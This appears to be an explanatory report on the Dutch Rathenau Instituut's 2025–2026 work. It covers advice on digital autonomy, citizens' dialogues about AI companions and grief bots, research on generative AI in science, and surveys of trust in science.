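In an April 2025 interview, Van Huijstee described digital autonomy as having a say or a choice in the digital services you use. By this definition, the dependence on a few large technology companies that Cuppen warned about in her lecture leaves the Netherlands with too little digital autonomy.

The Schoof cabinet published a national digitalisation strategy in 2025. One of its aims was to improve the citizen's "customer journey" through government services. The institute thought this a narrow view of what a government is for. In the Rathenau Instituut's *Van ‘klantreis’ naar mensenrechten* ("From customer journey to human rights"), sent before a debate on 29 September 2025, it gave members of parliament five recommendations:

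1. Make the protection of fundamental and human rights a priority of the strategy.
2. Hold a political debate on reforming digital infrastructure and the business models behind it.
3. Study the social effects of new technology early and set limits on its development and use.
4. Protect fundamental rights in European legislation, including when putting the EU's AI Act into practice.
5. Reduce dependence in every public sector and throughout the digital supply chain, beyond government cloud services.

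In the message, the institute said that the cabinet's aim of speeding up the use of AI could conflict with its aim of depending less on large technology companies. The companies that own the most widely used AI systems are the same cloud suppliers the government wanted to rely on less, so faster adoption could increase the dependence. The institute advised members to ask how much the government spends on these companies each year and to make sure that the government uses its buying power to support alternatives.

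The institute also acknowledged that most alternative AI systems were still at an early stage of development, which makes this advice hard to follow. A hospital that needs a good AI system now may find nothing suitable outside the large companies. But if every buyer waits, the alternatives will never have enough customers to improve. Central government is probably better placed than a hospital to take the risk of buying them early.

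The message also discussed chatbots that act as a friend, lover or therapist. Developers often build them to agree with the user and remember personal details, which can create an emotional bond. The AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine. The institute thought this insufficient, since people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine.

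When the Jetten cabinet took office in 2026, the institute returned to both subjects in *Naar een beter digitaal Nederland* ("Towards a better digital Netherlands"), a note to help policymakers work out the digital plans in the coalition agreement. The note calls for extra legal protection and stricter rules for chatbots that simulate human relationships.

The institute welcomed the cabinet's view that the country had become too dependent, but found the cabinet's direction on autonomy unclear. The cabinet had not said whether it wanted European companies to gain market share, part of the infrastructure to become publicly owned, or American companies to continue under stricter conditions. It also had not said how it would know when the country was autonomous enough. Meanwhile, the tax and customs authorities had recently decided to switch to Microsoft 365, and the research organisation TNO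 had reported a sharp rise in the government's use of generative AI, much of it running on American models.

The September 2025 advice had evidently not changed what these buyers did. Political interest in autonomy had grown, but the institute itself attributed this to geopolitics and to dependence on American companies, which Donald Trump's second term had brought to attention.

The note also connects this subject to Cuppen's disagreement with Wennink about growth. Following Wennink's report and a national AI plan, the coalition had made AI and digitalisation one of four priorities of its industrial policy. The institute supported innovation, but warned that society would benefit too little if the cabinet pushed organisations to adopt AI without asking which problems it should solve. It wrote that generative AI creates new problems in schools, and that digital "solutions" can hide older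 ones, such as the teacher shortage.

### Work for the intelligence service

The AIVD study is a good test of whether the institute stays independent when another organisation sets the question. The service wanted to know how it could keep protecting the Netherlands as technology transforms society. In *Signals for the Future*, Wals, Karstens and colleagues (2025) explored several scenarios. In one, people ten years from now communicate mainly through the platforms of powerful technology companies, and in another, citizens turn away from new technology.

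The institute addressed its advice on new data and oversight to the legislator rather than the AIVD. Eight months later, in August 2026, it returned to the subject on its own initiative in a message on the intelligence law. It also asked members of parliament to limit the services' use of new technology, to keep checks and balances in place if they simplify the law, and to make sure the services stay within their legal tasks. The institute is unlikely to have volunteered this message if it wanted more assignments from the AIVD.

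A client can still influence a study through the question it asks. The AIVD based its question on the assumption that it should adapt to new technology, which left less room to ask whether it should sometimes hold back. Wals and colleagues also consulted experts from the security field. Some of this is unavoidable, since few other people know how intelligence work is done. On the evidence so far, the institute's conclusions were independent even though the AIVD chose the question.

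### European sister institutes

Much of the institute's advice on platforms and AI concerns European law. A member of the House can ask a minister to argue in Brussels for middleware, but the Dutch parliament cannot by itself impose it on Instagram. The institute has therefore also addressed the EU directly. In October 2025 it sent the European Commission its views on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law on how online services treat consumers.

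The Rathenau Instituut also works through the EPTA network, which had fourteen full and ten associate members by July 2026. The network has added the elections report by Ex and colleagues to its shared database.

On 8 December 2025, organisations that advise European policymakers on science met in Brussels. The European Commission's Scientific Advisory Mechanism and the Rathenau Instituut, on behalf of EPTA, helped organise the meeting. The other participants included the Commission's ethics group, its Joint Research Centre and a network of European science academies.

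Cuppen and senior researcher Vincent Lagendijk led a discussion there about holding dialogues with citizens, drawing on the institute's experience with radioactive waste and biotechnology. They asked for what purposes an advisory organisation can hold a dialogue, and for what purposes it definitely should not. One bad purpose would be to win support for a decision officials have already made. They also asked how a dialogue differs from a focus group, and how to draw conclusions from a dialogue. The last question is probably the hardest, because a few dozen people who have discussed an issue for a day may no longer think like the rest of the population. The institute's annual report lists these questions but doesn't include any answers.

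The next day the institute took its EPTA colleagues to the European Parliament, on a visit it had planned with the Austrian and Catalan members and with STOA, the Parliament's own Panel for the Future of Science and Technology. The visitors wanted to better understand how European policy is made and how EPTA can exchange information with policymakers. France chaired EPTA that year, and its chair discussed the network's joint report for 2025, *Transforming the Energy Mix*, with an official from the Commission's energy department. The report compares the move to sustainable energy in several European countries, the United States and Japan. The Dutch institute contributed figures on the Netherlands and an analysis of the technical and social difficulties there.

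The members of the European Parliament on STOA's panel choose its subjects themselves, so every study has at least a few politicians who wanted it. The Rathenau Instituut often writes for members of parliament who never asked for its advice, but it can take up a subject that politicians have neglected, as it did with the intelligence law. A panel of politicians could have raised that subject only if enough of them had wanted to.

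In 2025 the institute interviewed organisations in 25 countries to find out how to strengthen GlobalTA, the worldwide network for technology assessment. It asked them how they work, which subjects they cover and how they relate to politics, science and society. That October, four of the institute's researchers gave a workshop on inflated expectations of new technology at EPTA's meeting in Bern. The institute later raised this problem with the Jetten cabinet, advising it to temper the hype, watch what new technology does in practice, and work with other countries in doing so.

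## Citizens' dialogues and research on AI in science, 2025–2026

At the request of the interior ministry, the institute organises dialogues around the country about the digital future, meaning the next ten to fifteen years. A dialogue is an organised conversation in which citizens weigh a technology and the values at stake. The institute was already facing the question of how to draw conclusions from a dialogue when Cuppen and Lagendijk raised it in Brussels.

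According to the Rathenau Instituut's *Methodologie bij het rapport 'Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?'* (2026), the researchers thought this necessary because public debate about digital technology mostly reacts to existing problems, and the same companies, experts and campaign groups tend to dominate it. Cuppen had made a similar complaint in "Valuable Voices".

The programme's three themes are social relationships, democratic society and the living environment. The institute visits four provinces for each theme, covering all twelve by the end. *Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst* (Van Trigt, 2026) dates the programme from 2025 to 2027, but the first meeting took place in November 2024 and the institute describes it as a four-year programme.

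### How a dialogue works

The institute holds citizens' panels, which each bring about 48 people together for a whole day. It also holds shorter local sessions in schools, libraries and community centres to reach people who would probably never sign up for a full day.

The research agency Motivaction recruits the panels from its own database and through social media. Candidates answer questions about their background, their vote at the last election and their use of digital technology. They also choose which of four futures is most likely: technology keeps improving our lives, dependence on it causes problems such as extreme loneliness, it completely changes how people relate to each other, or society adopts strict rules. Motivaction then selects a group that varies in age, location, politics and outlook. To explain this selection, the researchers cite Cuppen's own academic work, which argues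 that people with different backgrounds do not necessarily have different opinions. Community organisations invite the participants for the local sessions, and the institute does not try to make those groups representative.

At the panels on social relationships, participants sat at six tables of eight, each with a moderator from the institute. Before seeing any technology, they wrote down in pairs what mattered most to them in love, friendship, family life and death, with a list of values to help them find the words. They then walked through a small exhibition of existing, emerging and invented technology, and discussed whether any of those values had become more or less important.

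Later the participants described how they expected digital society to look in 2070 and how they wanted it to look. The two answers often differ, which makes people aware of their own assumptions. They ended the day by discussing a future they would like, the conditions they would set and who should be responsible for what, while an artist drew the result.

This produces untidy material, including drawings, postcards, notes on beer mats and reports moderators write straight after a session. Four of the authors sorted it in three rounds. They first grouped it by subject, noticed that the same worries recurred, and eventually arranged it by the role technology plays in people's relationships. Four panel members, two teachers and three people from community organisations commented on the findings.

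The results go to policymakers and politicians, and the institute also made a magazine for the general public. EPTA's *How Many Pixels Does a Hug Have?* (2026) is an English summary for the institute's European colleagues. The interior ministry is both the client and a recipient of the results, and one of its policy officers sits on the programme's seven-member advisory committee. This gives the findings a direct route into government, but it could also give the ministry influence over the analysis.

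### AI friends, therapists and grief bots

The programme's first report was the Rathenau Instituut's *Hoeveel pixels is een knuffel?* ("How many pixels is a hug?"), published in June 2026. It draws on panels in Groningen on 2 November 2024 and in Rotterdam on 1 February 2025, and on fourteen local sessions. The researchers put attendance at the local sessions at about 130, but the figures on their map add up to at least 194, including 133 secondary school pupils. On those figures, pupils made up nearly half of everyone who took part in the panels and local sessions. Their views are valuable in a study of AI friends, but the proportion matters when interpreting what the researchers write about "participants".

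The findings depend mostly on what people use the technology for:

| Role of the technology | Examples | Participants' views |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting people | Video calls, dating sites, location trackers, holograms | Mostly positive, though second best to meeting in person. Worries about safety, privacy and fakes. |
| Supporting people in their relationships | Therapy chatbots, practising social skills in virtual reality | Open to it under conditions, such as temporary use and professional supervision. |
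| Taking a person's place | AI friends and lovers, long-term use of a grief bot | Unease and indignation. Worries about dependence, sincerity and lost social skills. |

Some participants could imagine a grief bot helping someone say goodbye, but they objected much more strongly to one that continues the relationship for years. They also wanted to decide for themselves what happens to their data, voice and image after death. The institute calls this a right to digital mortality.

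Participants mainly objected that AI friends are too easy to get on with. Real friends contradict you and are sometimes unavailable, and people learn from that. A chatbot also belongs to a company that wants to make money, so participants doubted that the relationship could ever be equal. But some thought others should be free to use a grief bot if it helped them, and one participant would try an AI friend if it became normal.

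The institute turned these conversations into three lines of policy:

1. Continue the current approach of building human rights into digital systems, with clearer laws, stronger supervision and more responsible development.
2. Develop rules that limit the commercialisation of intimate relationships.
3. Look beyond the technology, by helping citizens use it responsibly and by tackling the loneliness and pressure that make an AI companion attractive.

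The institute cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that romantic chatbots placed more than 2,600 trackers on average. It also wants the government to prepare for grief bots in time, but the government considered it too early to give dead people's privacy further legal protection.

The proposal to limit commercialisation goes much further. An AI lover could protect its user's privacy and still replace human contact, so individual rights offer little help. The institute therefore appeals to a collective idea of human dignity, which allows the law to restrict a person's choices to protect something about human beings in general. Biomedical law already does this when it prohibits commercial trade in human tissue. Whether the comparison holds is far from settled. A lonely adult who enjoys talking to an AI companion might reasonably ask whose dignity the restriction protects. The institute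 leaves it to politicians to decide where the limit should be.

In her preface, Cuppen recalls a family holiday in Japan, where translation apps were useful but the most memorable moments came from chance meetings with people. She writes that participants want digital technology to enrich their social relationships rather than impoverish them. She suggests that government could help citizens deal with new technology, as well as promoting and regulating it. She does not mention limits on the sale of AI companions.

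In September 2026 the project leader, Willemine Willems, told van Trigt that there was "much discomfort and resistance" among the Dutch about the latest digital developments.

### What the dialogues can and cannot show

The institute says it was looking for as many different perspectives as possible and did not want to measure how strongly each group in society holds them. Selecting people partly on their opinions suits that aim better than drawing a small random sample, which could easily miss an unusual view. The two panels and the school classes do not represent the Dutch population, and the institute does not claim that they do.

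This answer also limits what anyone can conclude. Willems may well be right that there is "much discomfort", but it would take a survey to establish how common it is. The only insight the researchers describe as broadly shared is that most participants felt they had no control over the digital future.

A more serious gap is that people who have an AI companion hardly feature in the findings. Most participants could not imagine quickly befriending a chatbot. One woman, who had few people to talk to about her relationship, discussed it with ChatGPT, which she called her new boyfriend. But panel members encountered users of the companion app Replika mainly through stories on posters. Stricter rules would affect these users most, so a method that aims for a wide range of perspectives should have included more of them.

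The exhibition may also have steered the conversation. It included a clip from *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with his operating system, two clips from *Black Mirror*, a television series that usually shows technology harming people, and an invented advertisement for uploading your brain. The institute uses imaginary scenarios to stop people with technical knowledge from dominating the discussion, and an exhibition so that moderators can avoid the role of expert. It starts with everyday values to keep participants from treating the technology as a given.

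After seeing the exhibition, participants were still open to therapy chatbots and holograms, so it did not simply turn them against technology. But they found it hard to describe futures they wanted and mostly described ones they feared. The researchers took this as a sign of broad concern about the direction of society, though some of the fear could equally have come from *Black Mirror*. The institute promises to adjust its method as it goes along, and it could easily test this by showing one of the next panels more cheerful clips.

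The researchers' own ideas may also have had some influence. Between the two panels, Linda Kool, who co-wrote the report, published her proposal for a grief-bot register. According to the report, the idea appealed to many participants. Their wish for control seems genuine, since it also came up when they discussed other examples, but readers cannot tell whether participants or researchers thought of the register first.

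Dialogues are most useful for showing how people reason. When participants first heard about AI friends, many liked the idea, especially for lonely people. After more discussion, they realised that lonely people are also vulnerable, and that a chatbot might relieve the symptoms while making the loneliness worse. A survey would probably have recorded only their first reaction.

The discussion of Paro, a robot seal that calms people with dementia, is another example. One participant rejected it because it deceives the patient. Another compared it to giving a child a toy to keep your hands free. A third wanted to know whether the carer acted out of love and whether the patient benefited. Anyone writing rules for care robots can use those conditions, but a percentage for or against Paro would be of little help. However, politicians also answer to voters who have never discussed the matter.

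The institute also wants the dialogues to strengthen participants' own judgement, but there is less evidence that they do. Participants evaluated the day on a bingo card of statements about their experience, but the account of the method gives no results.

### AI and the future of science

The institute also used dialogue in its study of AI in science, this time with experts. The project ran from June 2025 to October 2026. EPTA's *AI and Science* explains that it looked at how AI changes the nature of scientific knowledge, as well as the work programme's questions about research quality and skills.

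The Rathenau Instituut (2026) was concerned that people in the Netherlands paid more attention to current uses of generative AI in science than to the longer term. Its researchers therefore interviewed experts, analysed documents and observed meetings. The institute then worked with stakeholders to draw up three desirable futures for the next ten to fifteen years, in which generative AI contributes to an accelerating science, a shared science or a science that remains a craft. On 31 March 2026, about 25 experts discussed possible policies (Rathenau Instituut, *Verslag dialoogbijeenkomst*, 2026).

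The institute gave advice before the final report. The Rathenau Instituut's *Wetenschapsbeleid onder druk* (2026), a March message to parliament, listed agreements on generative AI among five challenges for science policy. In May, the institute called for urgent guidelines, partly because it saw a sharp rise in fake articles written by AI, as reported in Cursor's *Rathenau warns against irresponsible AI use in science*. That month, one of its researchers wrote in Leiden Madtrics' *Universities must act now to regulate AI-use in science* that disciplines may need to draw up their own rules because they use AI in such different ways.

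The final report, *Regie over AI in de wetenschap* (roughly, "Taking control of AI in science"), followed in October. Monterie (2026), in *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap*, describes experts as strongly divided over the role generative AI should play. They have to choose between speeding science up and slowing it down, and between national and European investment in digital infrastructure, and decide how closely to work with companies. The institute's scenarios for 2040 range from science that makes little use of AI, with a legal ban on irresponsible uses, to science in which AI is central.

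The institute asked for choices on seven subjects: research integrity, training, publishing, funding, the way universities recognise and reward researchers, relations with society and business, and technological infrastructure. It welcomed guidelines but thought they would not be enough, because AI adds to problems in academic careers, funding and publishing, which were already overloaded and controversial before ChatGPT arrived. The institute warned that administrators and policymakers could lose control over important parts of the science system if they put off these choices.

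Starting from three contrasting futures may have made the experts' disagreement look sharper than an ordinary interview would have. The approach does fit Cuppen's view that open conflict helps people see what is at stake. The report names seven subjects for decision, but making those decisions will be harder, and administrators will still have conflicting aims after reading it.

### Ten mathematicians and physicists

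Researchers are meanwhile making many of these choices on their own. For *AI in de wetenschap 5*, the Rathenau Instituut interviewed ten mathematicians and physicists at Dutch universities. It published the results on 8 October 2026. AI advanced quickly in mathematics that autumn, so some of the habits described in the earlier interviews may already be out of date.

The ten mainly used commercial models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, often through subscriptions they had taken out and paid for themselves. They used AI in nearly every phase of their work, from summarising literature and testing ideas to writing code and polishing articles. Some relied on it to find errors in the logic or calculations of papers they were reviewing. A few were experimenting with agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. In theoretical physics, a group of agents can sharpen a research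 question, generate data, write code and help write the article.

The interviewees knew about the risks but had strong reasons to keep using AI. Universities expect them to publish a lot and to review other people's papers, and AI makes it easier to produce even more papers that need review. Many also work in tiny fields where a few international colleagues compete to reach the same result first. In such a field, a researcher may have only a chatbot to discuss technical questions with.

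Ten interviews cannot show how common any of this is. But they make the institute's broader argument more convincing, because a guideline on acceptable AI use would not reduce the pressure to publish. They also show how private subscriptions can increase dependence on foreign companies without any university deciding on it.

Mathematics is another example of why the experts' disagreement is hard to resolve. In June 2026 a group of mathematicians warned in the Leiden Declaration that AI was putting the core values of their field under pressure, and stressed that mathematics is about human understanding. Meanwhile, OpenAI was publishing its models' solutions to mathematical problems. Someone who mainly wants science to go faster will welcome a correct proof wherever it comes from, but someone who values science as a craft will think much of the work remains if no mathematician understands the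 proof.

### Trust in science

The institute also asks the Dutch public how much it trusts science. In 2025 the average was 7.5 out of 10, and Cuppen presented the results on national radio. The share of people with low trust had risen from about 10 to 15 per cent and the share with high trust from about 21 to 34 per cent, while the group in between had shrunk from roughly 69 to 51 per cent.

Average trust in science was 7.4 in 2026, according to Skipr's *Vertrouwen in wetenschap blijft ongeveer even hoog* (2026). Because the 2025 average hid the gap between the two groups, the new average is little indication of whether that gap has narrowed. People who feel they can live comfortably on their income trust science more than people who do not, whatever their level of education.

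Confidence in AI changed much more. In 2024, 60 per cent of respondents thought AI would solve great scientific challenges such as climate change and serious diseases. By 2026 only 37 per cent did, even though scientists were using AI more and more. The survey could measure this fall, which the dialogues could not, but a conversation would be a better way to find out the reasons for it.

Forty-six per cent of respondents would like their trust in science to increase. When the institute asked what this would take, they often mentioned less political interference and keeping commercial interests out. The wish to keep commercial interests out is awkward for scientists who do much of their daily work with the products of a few technology companies.

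The institute's November 2026 proposal for a national monitor of academic freedom also includes digital dependence. Cursor's *Rathenau calls for national academic freedom monitor* (2026) reports that the institute wants to start from a new UNESCO tool and add digital dependence, social safety and a closer look at funding.
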